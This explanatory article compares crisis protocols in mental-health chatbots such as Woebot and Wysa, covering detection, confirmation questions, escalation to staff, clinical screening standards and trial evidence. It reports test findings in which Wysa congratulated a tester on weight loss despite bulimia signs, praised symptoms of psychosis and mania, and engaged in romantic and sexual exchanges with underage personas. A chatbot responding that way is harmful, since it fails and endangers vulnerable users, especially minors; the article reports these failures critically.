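# Crisis protocols in therapy apps and general-purpose AI assistants

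## What a crisis protocol does, and how therapy apps and assistants differ

A crisis protocol is the fixed set of steps a chatbot product takes when a user may be in danger or may endanger someone else, such as when a message mentions suicide or self-harm or threatens another person. In some products the protocol only shows a helpline number, while in others it can lead to a phone call to a parent or a report to the police.

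Both purpose-built therapy apps and general-purpose assistants need a crisis protocol. A purpose-built therapy app is a chatbot designed and marketed for mental health support, whether or not it is a regulated medical device. Examples include Woebot, Wysa, Alongside, Sonar and the research chatbot Therabot. A general-purpose assistant is a chatbot built for any task, such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or Meta AI, which people also use for emotional support.

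Common Sense Media's *AI Mental Health Apps* (2026), a risk assessment by a US non-profit that rates technology for families, separates consumer therapy apps, which people download on their own, from institutional ones, which an organisation such as a school district buys and introduces. Wysa reports more than 6 million users in 105 countries for its consumer app. The school products are much smaller, with Alongside reporting over 100,000 students and Sonar over 25,000 young people. A consumer app may have only a user's email address, but a school product can reach adults responsible for the student. When the assessors simulated crises in Alongside and Sonar, a real person phoned the test account's guardian and notified the school within 15 minutes of the first disclosure.

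Assistants in their ordinary form share that handicap and have another. People usually open a therapy app because of their mood, but most people open an assistant for something else. In Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026), 42% of US adults said they use chatbots to search for information and 10% for emotional support or advice. The assistant's protocol therefore has to detect a rare crisis among many conversations about recipes, code and homework, some of which mention death for ordinary reasons.

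### How many people use each kind

Far more people use general-purpose assistants for emotional support than therapy apps. In autumn 2025, Mental Health UK's *Over one in three using AI Chatbots for mental health support* found that 37% of UK adults had used a chatbot for their mental health or wellbeing. Of those, 66% had used general-purpose chatbots and 29% had used mental health platforms such as Wysa or Woebot. Among the same users, 21% said a chatbot had given them useful information about managing suicidal thoughts, and 11% said they had received harmful information about suicide.

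Other British figures are similar. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that 33% of 2,028 participants had used AI for emotional purposes in the previous year, though only 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. The survey behind the Oxford Internet Institute's *UK adults increasingly seek emotional support and companionship from AI* (2026) found 31% among regular users of language models, a narrower group.

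American estimates are harder to reconcile. Pew found that 10% of adults ever use chatbots for emotional support, while *Help-Seeking in the Age of AI* (Ueda, Birnbaum and colleagues, 2026) found that 35% of 1,805 adults aged 18 to 49 used them to "discuss or deal with" mental health concerns at least once in a typical week. Age explains part of the gap, since *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (Pew Research Center, 2026) shows double the overall rate in that age group. Differences in wording and recruitment probably explain much of the rest. Ueda and colleagues drew on a commercial online panel and warn that their sample is not nationally representative. Pew's figure is the safer estimate for the adult population.

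*AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2026) reports a November 2025 survey of 1,009 Americans aged 12 to 21. Of these, 19.2% had asked a chatbot for advice when sad, angry, nervous or stressed, up from 13.1% in a similar survey a year earlier. Among those who had asked, 63.3% had told nobody about it.

Most of this use has nothing to do with suicide, but people with suicidal thoughts may use chatbots more heavily than others. In the sample of Ueda and colleagues, respondents with suicidal thoughts had about 2.4 times the odds of being heavy users, after adjustment for other characteristics. A single survey cannot show whether the suicidal thoughts or the heavy use came first. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) provides the best figure from a product's own data. It estimates that 0.15%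 of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. OpenAI calls the estimate initial and expects it to change as its methods do.

### The five steps

The same five steps serve to compare products that otherwise have little in common. A product need not have all of them.

1. Detection. The software marks a message, or a run of messages, as a possible sign of danger. It may match words against a list, or use a classifier (a program trained to sort text into categories), or rely on the language model that is writing the replies.
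2. Confirmation. A confirmation step is a question asking the user whether the detected risk is real before the protocol continues.
3. Response in the chat. The user sees in-chat resources: helpline numbers such as 988 in the United States, emergency advice, or exercises. In a scripted flow the software selects messages and choices that people wrote in advance. Otherwise a language model composes the reply.
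4. Human review. A trained person at the company or a partner reads the flagged conversation and decides what to do.
5. Outside notification or law-enforcement referral. Somebody other than the user hears about it. A notification goes to a parent, a school or a contact the user has chosen, and a referral goes to the police.

Escalation means moving a case out of the ordinary chat into any of the last three steps.

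At the third step, clinicians can vet a scripted reply line by line before anyone sees it, but the script can't respond to what the person has just said. A reply composed during the conversation can, but nobody has checked it. Clinicians also don't fully agree on what a good reply looks like. When OpenAI had them rate ChatGPT's answers in sensitive conversations, their agreement with one another ranged from 71% to 77%.

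### Missed cases and false alarms

Crisis detection cannot eliminate both missed crises and false alarms. A classifier typically gives each message a score, and the company decides what score starts the protocol. A low threshold catches more veiled signs of crisis but also flags more jokes, song lyrics and exaggeration. Raising it reduces these false alarms, but the system then misses more people in danger.

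Rarity makes this worse. OpenAI compares the problem to testing for a rare disease. When very few people have the condition, even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. Classifiers also err in the other direction. OpenAI admits in *Helping people when they need it most* that some content its safeguards should have blocked got through, usually because the classifier underestimated its severity. A miss at the first step can also keep the later steps from happening. In Common Sense Media's tests, Alongside labelled at least one disclosure of suicidal thoughts "Risk Level: None", and a school counsellor relying on the dashboard might have passed over it.

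The harm a false alarm does depends on the response it triggers. A helpline number shown to someone who was joking causes a moment's irritation. If a stranger reads the conversation, the user loses some privacy, and a police visit is a serious event for anyone. So it makes sense for a product to show resources on thin evidence and to require much more before it contacts anyone. A confirmation step is an easy way to filter out false alarms, but a person in danger who answers "no" may be missed.

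It is fair to expect software to flag what a user has written, but not to predict what the user will do. The trial protocol *Using a Safety Planning Mobile App to Address Suicidality in Young People* notes that suicidal behaviour remains extremely difficult to predict, even for experienced clinicians. Recent clinical guidelines recommend against using risk scales to predict suicide or repeated self-harm in young people.

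### Two clinical standards

Clinicians had to judge how serious a disclosure is, and decide how to respond, long before chatbots existed. Two of their tools are useful standards for comparison.

The Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale (C-SSRS) grades what a person reports about suicidal thoughts and actions. According to the Columbia Lighthouse Project's *A Unique Suicide Risk Screening Tool*, three US universities developed it for a 2007 study of adolescents with depression, and in 2012 the Food and Drug Administration declared it the standard for measuring suicidal thoughts and behaviour in clinical trials. Asking the questions requires no mental health training.

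The Columbia Lighthouse Project's screener, the short version of the *Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale*, has at most six questions. Question 1 is whether the person has wished to be dead, or to go to sleep and not wake up. Question 2 is whether they have had actual thoughts of killing themselves. Questions 3 to 5 are used only if the answer to question 2 is yes. They cover whether the person has been thinking about how they might do it, whether they have had some intention of acting, and whether they have started to work out a plan and meant to carry it out. Question 6 is whether they have ever done, started or prepared to do anything to end their life, and if so, whether that was within the past three months. According to the review *Instruments to assess suicide risk*, the full scale rates suicidal ideation from 1 (a wish to be dead) to 5 (intent with a plan), and has further sections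 on the intensity of the thoughts, on behaviour, and on the physical harm done by any attempt.

Each organisation then sets its own thresholds for action. The Columbia Lighthouse Project asks users of the scale not to treat low or moderate risk like high risk. High risk calls for safety precautions and further assessment, while an outpatient referral can be enough for lower risk. In the Project's experience, only 1 to 2% of people screened need more acute care. A chatbot that answers every dark remark with the same emergency message doesn't distinguish between these levels of risk.

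The Project also addresses the fear that asking about suicide plants the idea. It cites a review of 13 papers published between 2001 and 2014, none of which found a statistically significant increase in suicidal thoughts. This is decent support for a confirmation step, but the papers predate today's chatbots, so applying the finding to them is an assumption.

The scale grades a crisis; the safety plan of Stanley and Brown (2008), in *Stanley-Brown Safety Plan*, gives the person something to do in one. It is a written list, prepared for use in a crisis, and it has six steps, which the Mozambican trial protocol *Safety planning and transdiagnostic cognitive behavioral therapy for adolescent suicide prevention* sets out in order:

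1. recognise the warning signs of a crisis
2. use coping strategies that need no one else
3. turn to people and places that offer distraction
4. ask family or close friends for help
5. contact health professionals or emergency services
6. make the surroundings safer by reducing access to means of self-harm

The order of the steps matters. *Safety Planning for Youth in the Emergency Department Who Have Suicide Risk* notes that the early steps do not require the person to tell anyone they are in crisis, which suits someone who is alone or ashamed.

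The evidence for the safety plan is good by the standards of this field. *Mental health app crisis support assessment framework* summarises a study of 1,640 emergency patients at five US veterans' hospitals. Over six months, patients who received a safety plan and follow-up phone calls were about 45% less likely to engage in suicidal behaviour than patients who received usual care. The study was quasi-experimental, so the groups may have differed from the start, and it tested the plan and the calls together. The patients also had help from staff, and making the plan normally takes a patient and a practitioner 30 to 45 minutes. An app that offers only the form provides one part of what the study tested, and a user who first sees the form during a crisis gets it late.

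### Danger to oneself and danger to others

Both standards concern danger to oneself. Neither grades a threat against another person, and products have reason to handle the two differently.

When users are a danger to themselves, a helpline number shown in the conversation reaches the person who needs protection. There is a fair chance that they will welcome it. According to the Columbia Lighthouse Project, almost everyone considering suicide is ambivalent about dying, and many find it a relief to talk. Contacting someone else against the user's wishes might save a life, but it might also teach the user to keep quiet next time. That would be a real harm if most users have told no one else that they confide in the chatbot, as McBain and colleagues found among young people.

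When a user threatens someone else, the person at risk is outside the conversation and may not know about the threat. If the user is set on acting, nothing on the screen will protect that person. Protection has to come from outside the chat, often from the police, which makes human review and referral to law enforcement far more important here. A false alarm can also do serious harm, because it can send police to the home of someone who was drafting a thriller or venting about a boss.

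### One user, followed through each product

The product comparisons all use the same example of a self-directed crisis. An adult, alone at night, writes that they do not want to wake up tomorrow, then writes that they did not mean it.

The opening message is almost the same as question 1 of the *Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale* (C-SSRS). The scale's primary-care version explicitly counts a wish to fall asleep and not wake up as a "wish to be dead", the lowest of the scale's five levels of ideation. The message does not mention suicide, so a word list built around that term would miss it. It could equally come from someone who dreads a meeting in the morning.

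The retraction is harder to interpret. It may be true, or it may come from embarrassment, worry about what the product will do next, or the ambivalence that the Columbia Lighthouse Project describes. The screener calls for asking question 2 regardless, and question 6 even if the answer to question 2 is "no". By that standard, the product should keep asking questions after a retraction, rather than stop or send an ambulance because of the original message alone.

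For each product, it matters whether the software detects the opening message, whether it asks about that message or simply accepts the retraction, what it shows on the screen, and whether any person ever reads the exchange or hears about it. This user is an adult, so there may be no guardian or school to phone. The user's path through each product is based only on company documents and published tests, and any step they don't describe counts as unknown.

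## Woebot: helplines offered by script, with no staff watching

When Woebot, one of the first therapy chatbots, detected worrying language, it offered a list of helplines and then some coping exercises. Nobody at the company read the conversation as it happened. Woebot Health, based in San Francisco, launched the chatbot on Facebook Messenger in 2017 and closed the app on 30 June 2025. The company reported in *Woebot, your behavioral health copilot*, a booklet for health systems, that it had supported 1.5 million people by September 2024.

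### Conversations written in advance

Writers trained in cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT, a structured therapy that works on unhelpful thoughts and habits) and similar approaches worked with clinicians to write the conversations in the public version of Woebot. The software selected the conversation a user needed but did not compose replies itself.

It did this by classifying what people typed. In describing its use of AI, Woebot Health gives five examples of what it classifies: the user's problem, their mood, what they are doing, whether they have stopped following the prompts, and whether their language is concerning. In the company's illustration, a user writes that they worry their coworkers don't like them. Woebot replies that this sounds like stress or anxiety and a relationship problem, and asks whether that is right.

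Large language models changed little about this in the public app. Gallagher and Srinivasan, product managers at Woebot Health, wrote in *AI at Woebot Health* (2023) that the company used these models most often for the same kind of sorting. It allowed generated replies only in studies that an ethics board had approved.

A chatbot that sends only vetted, prewritten replies can't improvise something harmful to a suicidal user. It can still misclassify a message and respond to a disclosure of suicidal thoughts with a script written for low mood.

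### The detector and the question that followed

Company researchers describe two methods of detecting concerning language. *A Relational Agent Intervention for Adolescents Seeking Mental Health Treatment*, by Chiauzzi, Robinson and colleagues, sets out the protocol for a trial of the teenage version, in which the detector compared free text with a prepared list of words and phrases. *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health*, by Campellone, Flom and colleagues, reports on a later trial in adults and describes a classifier trained on labelled examples. The labellers' instructions defined concerning language as "clear intent to harm themselves or others", or a reference to recent action.

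That definition is narrow. On the Columbia screener, intent comes up only at question 4, after the wish to be dead, thoughts of suicide and thoughts about how to do it. A classifier that followed the instructions exactly would not flag any of those three. A real classifier may well flag more than its instructions require, but Woebot Health's *Technically advanced. Responsible AI* gives no error rates that would show whether it does. The company says only that clinical psychologists helped develop the detector and that staff continually tested its accuracy.

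The definition also covers harm to others, but the company describes no separate response to it. A user who threatened someone else would apparently have been offered the same helplines.

After a detection, Woebot asked whether the user wanted a list of resources, which included emergency numbers and suicide hotlines. It then offered tools for dealing with upsetting thoughts and emotions in the moment. The teenage version also reminded the user that the app was not a crisis service.

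This question asked whether the user wanted phone numbers, so it did not confirm whether the danger was real. It worked well enough for false alarms, because a user who had been joking could decline and carry on. But a user in danger could decline too, and the company's descriptions include no second attempt and no question about suicidal thoughts. Gallagher and Srinivasan list user control of the conversation among the company's design principles. That principle makes sense when the choice is between two exercises for anxiety, but in a possible crisis, showing the numbers without asking would hardly have inconvenienced the user.

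### Clinical design without clinical monitoring

Clinicians helped to write Woebot's conversations and build its detector, but they did not monitor what users wrote. Woebot Health states in its standard notice that its staff do not review or assess concerning language "in real-time for intervention", and that it does not use the data to manage a potential crisis or any other patient safety issue.

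The same notice appears in the booklet for health systems, which could buy a monthly subscription and give patients access codes. According to HLTH's *Woebot Health Is Shutting Down Its App* (2025), primary care providers at Virtua Health in New Jersey offered Woebot to patients who were waiting for an appointment or already in therapy. There, 76% of patients' engagement with the app fell outside traditional support hours. The company presented this as a benefit, and it was one, but it also means most of the use came when clinic staff were least likely to be available.

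The booklet describes an analytics platform that gives clinicians results from depression and anxiety questionnaires across a patient population, and a connection to the medical record. It does not mention an alert to the clinician when the detector finds something.

The arrangement was the same for teenagers. In the adolescent edition of *Woebot, your behavioral health copilot*, Woebot Health invites readers aged 13 to 17 to start chatting if it is 3 a.m. and they have nobody to talk to. The notice about staff not reviewing chats appears a little later.

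Woebot Health had a Safety Assessment Committee of clinical, regulatory and medical experts, who assessed data from trials and consumer use. A committee like this can notice a pattern and have a script rewritten, but it can't help a user during a conversation.

The company was open about this and repeated the notice across its documents, but users may not have taken it in. In the same booklets, the company claimed that Woebot forms a bond with users within three to five days, comparable to the bond with a human therapist. Someone who felt that way about the app might easily have expected help from it.

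### A trial in which staff did respond

Woebot Health could connect the detector to a person, and in one study it did. For their trial at a children's hospital in Virginia, Chiauzzi and colleagues added an escalation procedure to the teenage app:

1. The detector flagged concerning language.
2. The teenager confirmed that the concern was real.
3. Woebot told them that it would notify someone on the hospital's care team.
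4. The app sent a secure alert to clinical staff, who were on call around the clock.
5. A licensed clinician contacted the teenager, assessed their safety and referred them to emergency services if necessary.

The researchers built this "for the purposes of this study", and Woebot Health paid for the on-site staff. Study staff also phoned parents at weeks 2, 4, 6 and 8. The public app already had the detector, so the study version differed mainly in having staff watching.

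The results don't show how well the procedure worked, because staff recorded only six safety events, far too few to judge a detector. Robinson, Williams and colleagues report on a conference poster that 141 teenagers took part, 71 with Woebot and 70 in an online CBT skills group led by a clinician. Staff learned of safety events through the detector, the calls to parents, or reports from participants to the study team or hospital. They recorded three events in each group, and none was a serious adverse event.

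### Whom the trials left out

The hospital trial was also unlikely to produce many crises, because participants had passed two risk screens. The clinic's ordinary triage sent anyone with suicidal thoughts in the previous two weeks, or a current risk to themselves or others, to fuller assessment and individual treatment. The study then excluded teenagers who reported suicidal thoughts with a plan or intent, or who had attempted suicide in the past 12 months. Each participant also needed a family "willing and able" to discuss safety planning if suicidal symptoms appeared, according to Veeva's registry entry, *Feasibility and Acceptability of W-GenZD vs CBT-light Teletherapy for Adolescents*.

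Other Woebot trials had similar exclusion criteria. Campellone and colleagues excluded adults who had a suicidal plan or intent, or who had attempted suicide in the past year. Veeva's entry for a second adolescent trial, *Digital Therapeutic vs Educational App for Depression Among Adolescents*, lists nearly the same exclusion and requires contact details for a parent or guardian.

There is good reason for these exclusions, since assigning a suicidal teenager to a self-help app may keep them from better care. But the exclusions limit what the results can support. Robinson and colleagues found that Woebot reduced symptoms of depression about as well as the skills group over four weeks among teenagers with routine needs and an involved family. Chiauzzi and colleagues caution that their findings may not extend to young people with more acute symptoms. An absence of serious events is also roughly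 what one would expect among people chosen for their low risk. None of these trials tested whether offering a list of helplines helps someone who is close to suicide.

People using the public app did not go through this triage. New Atlas describes it as a subscription-free chatbot, so someone the trials would have turned away could have been using it alone.

### The detector in front of a language model

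In October 2023 Campellone and colleagues recruited 160 adults for a two-week trial of generated replies. A version of Woebot with a large language model went to 81 of them, and a rules-based version went to the other 79. In the version with the model, the existing detector checked every free-text message first. If it flagged a message, the software did not send it to the model and instead gave the user the option to view "Helplines". A second classifier checked unflagged messages for off-topic text before the model could reply. The software then checked the reply for banned words and formatting errors.

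With this order, a message that the detector flagged would never receive an improvised answer. If the detector missed a disclosure, the message could go on to a model whose instructions covered diagnosis, medical advice, offensive language and off-topic questions, but not suicide. The remaining safeguard was Microsoft's Azure content filter, which included self-harm among its categories.

Campellone and colleagues report that all 2,207 generated replies passed their review, which checked for advice, diagnosis, offensive language and answers to off-topic questions. A friendly reply to a suicidal message that the detector had missed could have passed all four checks, so the 100% success rate provides very little evidence about missed cases.

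The detector flagged at least one message from 25% of the people using the generative version and 17% of those using the rules-based version, or about one participant in five within two weeks. The sample excluded anyone who reported a suicidal plan or intent. Most of the flags may have been false alarms, or some participants may have told the chatbot things they had not told the recruiters, or written about harming someone else. The paper does not report how many flags were correct, so it is unclear which explanation is right. At that rate, though, a company would have needed many staff to read every flagged conversation.

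### The closure in 2025

Woebot Health announced the closure by email in April 2025. Users had until 30 June to download their conversations, and the company promised to anonymise account data after 31 July.

Speaking to the health news site STAT, founder Alison Darcy blamed the shutdown on the cost and difficulty of meeting the Food and Drug Administration's requirements for marketing authorisation (Aguilar, 2025, *What a therapy bot shutdown says about AI regulation*). These were a problem even before the company tried to add generative AI. The agency had also given developers no guidance on how to test products based on large language models, which made that step even more uncertain.

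In 2021 the FDA gave its Breakthrough Device designation, a status short of authorisation, to WB001, an eight-week Woebot programme for postpartum depression. The general app had no authorisation, and the company offered it as a possible addition to clinical care. The requirements Darcy describes would therefore have most affected the treatments the company hoped to sell.

Darcy's explanation is a founder's account of a business decision, and investors may have seen it differently. New Atlas reports that Woebot raised $123 million. Her explanation, as Aguilar gives it, does not concern how Woebot handled crises, so the closure is not evidence for or against the protocol. Darcy kept a team of nine working on a new product, this time outside the agency's remit.

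### The example user in Woebot

The adult who writes at night that they do not want to wake up tomorrow might not have triggered Woebot's detector. The message expresses no clear intent and mentions no recent action, so it falls outside Campellone and colleagues' definition. An older word list might have included the phrase, but its contents are unknown.

If the detector missed the message, Woebot would probably have treated it as an ordinary problem. It might have asked whether the problem was low mood, or even trouble sleeping. The user, who by then wanted to take the remark back, could have agreed and gone on to an exercise.

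If the detector caught it, Woebot would have asked whether the user wanted a list of resources. A user who had just written that they did not mean it might well have said no, and would then have received coping tools without seeing a phone number. The company doesn't describe any special handling of a retraction, or any follow-up like question 2 of the Columbia screener, which covers actual thoughts of suicide. Either way, nobody at Woebot Health would have read the exchange that night or contacted anyone about it.

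## Wysa: a scripted SOS flow with a safety plan

Wysa, another chatbot built around CBT exercises, asks whether the user is in danger before offering crisis tools, whereas Woebot offered phone numbers without asking. A user who says yes gets a set of tools called SOS, which includes a safety plan and helplines. A user who says the app got it wrong returns to the ordinary chat. Nobody at the company monitors conversations in the consumer app in real time, so whether a user gets these tools depends largely on their answer.

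### From the SOS button to the safety plan

There are two ways into the flow. One is an SOS button, which Wysa describes as always visible, and the other is through the conversation itself. Wysa (2024) sets out the steps:

1. The software notices a possible crisis in what the user types, especially a mention of suicidal thoughts, self-harm, trauma or abuse.
2. It asks the user to confirm the risk.
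3. It lists local helplines and urges the user to contact one immediately.
4. It checks whether the user has made contact.
5. It helps the user build a safety plan and guides them through grounding exercises, such as breathing and mindfulness techniques.

Someone who presses the button goes straight to the crisis tools, so they can get help even when the detector would have missed what they had to say, provided they think to press it. The check at step 4 also improves on Woebot.

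The wording of the confirmation question can affect who sees helplines. According to Wysa's *AI and IAPT the pathway forward Webinar* (2022), helplines appeared if the software found risk words and the user confirmed "that they are thinking of ending their life". Someone at the lowest level of the Columbia scale, who wishes they would not wake up but has no thought of killing themselves, could honestly answer no. The 2024 description also covers thoughts of self-harm, but the same person could still truthfully say no.

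The safety plan contains warning signs, calming activities, reasons to live and important contacts. This covers much of the Stanley-Brown plan, but the company's list omits the last step, which is to make the person's surroundings safer. Common Sense Media found that none of the apps it tested addressed this step, although it is among the best-supported measures in suicide prevention. A practitioner would raise it in a clinic, but a person filling in the plan alone may not think of it.

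Wysa's description of the SOS flow does not mention threats against other people. A user who made such a threat would presumably stay in the ordinary chat or be sent to tools meant for suicidal users.

### Scripts for crises, a language model for the rest

As Scientific American explained, Wysa's replies were once all scripted and approved by clinicians, like Woebot's.

Eight years after Wysa's founding, its co-founder and chief executive, Jo Aggarwal, wrote in the company's *Responsible (Generative) AI for Mental Health* that Wysa was adding generative AI. Its own rule-based system would still decide what each reply had to achieve and in what order. Aggarwal ruled out using generative AI in "high-risk scenarios", including conversations about trauma, self-harm and suicidality, which would stay on the existing escalation pathways.

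According to the June 2026 revision of Wysa's *Global Privacy Policy* (2017), the chat now uses outside large language models by default, and the company also uses them to classify conversations for risk. This is compatible with Aggarwal's rule if a language model flags the message and a script then answers it. It could be an improvement, because a language model is more likely than a word list to recognise a veiled remark about dying.

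The rule protects only users whose risk the software has recognised. When the software misses a crisis, the person continues talking to the generative part of the app. In MobiHealthNews' *Q&A*, a developer of a scripted chatbot accepts that AI will never catch everything people say, and explains that the company's clinicians therefore write replies that will do no harm if the software has misunderstood. A language model composes replies that no clinician has vetted in advance, and it can respond warmly to the very detail that should have signalled a crisis. The company says that every generated reply passes safety checks and that staff frequently review samples, but those reviews happen too late to help the person during the conversation.

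### Why Wysa keeps users anonymous

People can use the consumer app without logging in or giving their name. The company argues in its privacy policy that collecting as little personal data as possible leaves less to misuse. It also offers anonymity to encourage candour. In the press release for the company's crisis study, Aggarwal calls AI conversations crucial for people who are not comfortable discussing their worries with another person.

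Both reasons are sensible. Records of suicidal thoughts are among the most sensitive data, and many young people who confide in chatbots have told nobody else. Wysa also claims that patients often open up to its chatbot three times faster than to a human therapist, but the company's page making this claim cites no study.

Anonymity prevents the company from alerting anyone outside the app if a user confirms suicidal thoughts and then stops replying. The safety plan already holds the contacts the user considers important, so the app could still offer to message one of them, with the user's agreement and without the company learning anyone's name. In the flow Wysa describes, the user has to contact them.

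Under the policy, anonymity also depends on how someone gets the app. If an employer or health service supplies it, Wysa may tell that institution when the software detects an apparent emergency. Staff in Wysa's human coaching service can phone the user or someone the user trusts.

### What the 82% figure measures

The company has published more about how people use its crisis tools than Woebot Health did. Wysa's *The Role of AI in Mental Health Crises* covers 19,950 users in 99 countries and more than 53,000 conversations. Over one year, 1,038 users (5.2%) had a crisis instance. In 82% of these instances, the software flagged something and the user confirmed thoughts of self-harm or suicide. In the other 18%, the user opened the SOS tools without being prompted.

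Wysa announced the results under the headline "AI detects 82% of mental health app users in crisis". The 82% is the share of crises known to the company that the software flagged and the user confirmed. Wysa could know about a crisis only if the user confirmed a flag or pressed the button. The study does not support the headline, because a detection rate has to count all the real crises among the app's users.

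If there were 100 known instances, 82 would come from the detector and 18 from the button. If the detector also missed another 100 suicidal users who did not press the button, it would have caught 82 of 200 crises, or 41%, but the published figure would still be 82%. If Wysa removed the button, the published figure would rise to 100% without the detector catching any more cases.

The crisis instances also exclude people whom the software flagged correctly but who denied being in crisis, because only confirmed flags count. The published summary does not include the number of flags users rejected, so readers cannot estimate false alarms either.

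Only 2.4% then chose to call a helpline, although the app repeatedly encouraged them to. If that percentage applies to all 1,038 users, it is about 25 people. The safety plan was the most popular tool, chosen by 49.2%, and 46.6% used grounding exercises.

The company concludes that few people in distress feel ready to seek professional help, so alternatives are valuable. That may well be right, but its announcement does not explain how it counted calls, and the total could omit people who used another phone or woke a relative. Even if the true figure were several times higher, it would be a reason to doubt any protocol that ends with a phone number on a screen.

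The published results don't show whether the alternatives worked, because they cover which tools people opened but not how those people fared afterwards, and there was no comparison group. The company also reports that 400 users have said the app saved their life. Those accounts are evidence that the app has helped some people, but people it failed are much less likely to write in.

### How the May 2026 assessment worked

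The company's data leave out users whose crises it never recorded, but an outside test can show some of what happens to them. Common Sense Media worked with Stanford Medicine's Brainstorm Lab, an academic group focused on mental health innovation, on its May 2026 assessment. Five researchers and evaluators had over 3,100 exchanges with five apps between 15 January and 29 April 2026. Three were consumer apps (Wysa, Earkick and Youper) and two were school products (Alongside and Sonar).

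The researchers posed as users aged 8 to 15. Their conversations covered 13 conditions and concerns, including anxiety, eating disorders, psychosis, self-harm and suicidal thoughts. They began with everyday problems such as stress at school and moved on to more serious ones. In some tests the invented user disclosed everything in one message, in some the signs emerged gradually, and in others the user disclosed something and then took it back. Psychiatrists at the Brainstorm Lab reviewed all the transcripts against clinical standards.

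This is a good way to find out whether a protocol can fail, but it doesn't show how often it does. The assessors describe patterns without giving counts. They used one test account for Wysa and don't say how many of the exchanges were with it. They also didn't study outcomes for real teenagers or whether teenagers act on advice to seek help. The institute that ran the tests takes money from industry, including makers of some products it evaluates, though it says companies have no influence over the results.

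The assessment's general statements about consumer apps may not apply to Wysa, because some of the worst behaviour came from other apps, often unnamed. For example, the assessors write that the consumer apps responded to crises by ending the conversation or telling the user to seek help, without giving a specific hotline number. This describes Wysa poorly, since the assessors saw it start a safety plan. Their separate statement that Wysa did not reliably provide a number fits the rest of their evidence better.

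### "You misunderstood"

When a tester expressed suicidal intent or mentioned self-harm, Wysa offered options to establish whether the crisis was real. Testers who chose "You misunderstood" could move straight to a new topic without a second question. According to Common Sense Media, the app kept no note of what they had said for later.

That exit is appropriate for someone who was quoting a song lyric, but a person who regrets having said anything can use it just as easily. The assessors recommend that an app ask a further question after the first "no", as a clinician would before accepting the denial.

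Wysa could easily ask a second question and show the helplines on the same screen as the options. Neither change would require it to identify anyone or hire staff to read conversations.

Several times during testing, Wysa started its crisis protocol but couldn't find a safety plan the tester had made earlier the same day. On one occasion it replied, "Uh-oh! I can't find your safety plan", and prompted the tester to create a new one. According to the company's own figures, people in crisis chose the safety plan more often than any other tool.

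Anonymity does not explain the fault, because the chat remembers users' messages and choices, according to the privacy policy, and an app can store a plan on a phone without identifying the user.

### Crises that never reached the question

Other test conversations never reached the confirmation step. In one, a tester described several signs of bulimia, including vomiting that made them feel better and a physical mark that clinicians learn to recognise. Wysa asked about feelings and offered breathing exercises. It started its crisis protocol only when the tester named a particular medicine. At another point, it celebrated the user's weight loss and asked how to keep up the momentum.

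The results for psychosis and mania were similar. A tester said they could see the future, and Wysa called this "a fantastic source of inspiration and creativity". In another conversation, the user described typical symptoms of mania, including racing thoughts and an inflated sense of power, then announced a sudden solo trip into the woods without any devices. Wysa treated the trip as a peaceful break in nature.

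Common Sense Media calls such failures "missed breadcrumbs". Each message could be innocent, and the danger appears only when someone reads them together. A detector that scores messages one at a time would struggle to catch this, however accurate each score was. Generated replies also did the most damage in these cases. An old scripted reply might have missed the eating disorder too, but a clinician would hardly have approved one that congratulated the user on it.

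How much of this belongs in a crisis protocol is debatable. Wysa built SOS mainly for suicide and self-harm, whereas someone with bulimia or a first episode of psychosis needs a doctor more than a suicide line. But both conditions can be medical emergencies, and a therapy app is an obvious place to mention them. The assessors ask for separate pathways with urgent referral, which seems right.

The assessors gave Wysa an overall rating of "Unacceptable" for young people. The rating reflected its crisis response, but also that it encouraged romantic messages from an underage test user and played a game with sexual content with a 13-year-old persona. The two school products received much better ratings, chiefly because their staff contacted adults. The assessors want Wysa closed to under-18s until an independent party has verified its escalation procedure and its handling of eating disorders,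 psychosis and mania.

### Aggarwal's reply

Aggarwal responded to the assessment in Malinsky's CNBC report, *Some AI mental health apps are harmful for kids, says report*. She welcomed the scrutiny but said the assessors had tested the free consumer app, not the separate product for children and young people. She described the consumer app as a "bounded, evidence-based self-help tool for adults", not a crisis service, and said its safety protocols matched that role. She added that the company had already addressed some of the problems, including retrieval of the safety plan.

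The first point is correct, and Common Sense Media states it in a scope note to its ratings. Schools and health boards, mainly in the United Kingdom, provide Wysa's product for young people, and the findings don't show how well that product works. But a teenager who searches an app store will find the consumer app.

The claim that the app is for adults is less convincing. On its product page, Wysa says users must be at least 18, then tells those between 13 and 18 to read the terms with a parent or guardian to see whether they are eligible. The app stores rate the app as suitable for much younger children. In Wysa's *From Promise to Practice*, the company's chief psychologist, Smriti Joshi, quotes a 14-year-old American student among its satisfied users, though she does not say which version he had. The app never asked the testers their age. But the June 2026 privacy policy lists an age range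 and parental consent status from the app store among the data Wysa receives, so the company may now be able to treat a 13-year-old differently from an adult.

The user's age also has little bearing on the "You misunderstood" exit. Adults hide suicidal thoughts too, and the Columbia screener does not drop its later questions just because someone is over 18. Aggarwal's reply, as Malinsky reports it, does not mention this exit.

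Wysa says on its product page that the app is not designed to assist with crises, but advertises "crisis detection and escalation" on the same page. The company also presents the SOS tools as a lifeline in its study and offers "self-contained 24/7 SOS support" in its listing for UK public-sector buyers. A company can fairly say that its app is no substitute for emergency care, but if it sells the app on its crisis features, it should expect people to judge those features. Joshi herself writes that AI support "must never operate in isolation" and must connect to care teams, but in the consumer app it operates in isolation unless the user phones for help.

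A repaired safety plan would be welcome, but so far the only evidence of the repair is the company's word, since Malinsky reports no independent check. On balance, the reply narrows the assessment's finding without overturning it. The assessment is strong evidence that the consumer app was unsafe for teenagers in early 2026, and it reveals a flaw in the confirmation step that also affects adults. Nobody has measured how often Wysa fails adults with suicidal thoughts, and the assessment is only weak evidence about that rate.

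### Copilot: a therapist sees the incident later

The company also sells Wysa Copilot, a version of the app that lets therapists assign exercises and exchange messages with patients between appointments. According to Wysa, NHS Talking Therapies services in England have selected it, and it is available to practices with ten or more clinicians.

The protocol begins in much the same way. When the software flags a patient as high-risk, it urges them to call emergency services and offers calming tools. It then records the incident for the therapist. Patients choose whether to share chat transcripts, but according to the privacy policy, information about safety or risk goes to the clinician automatically.

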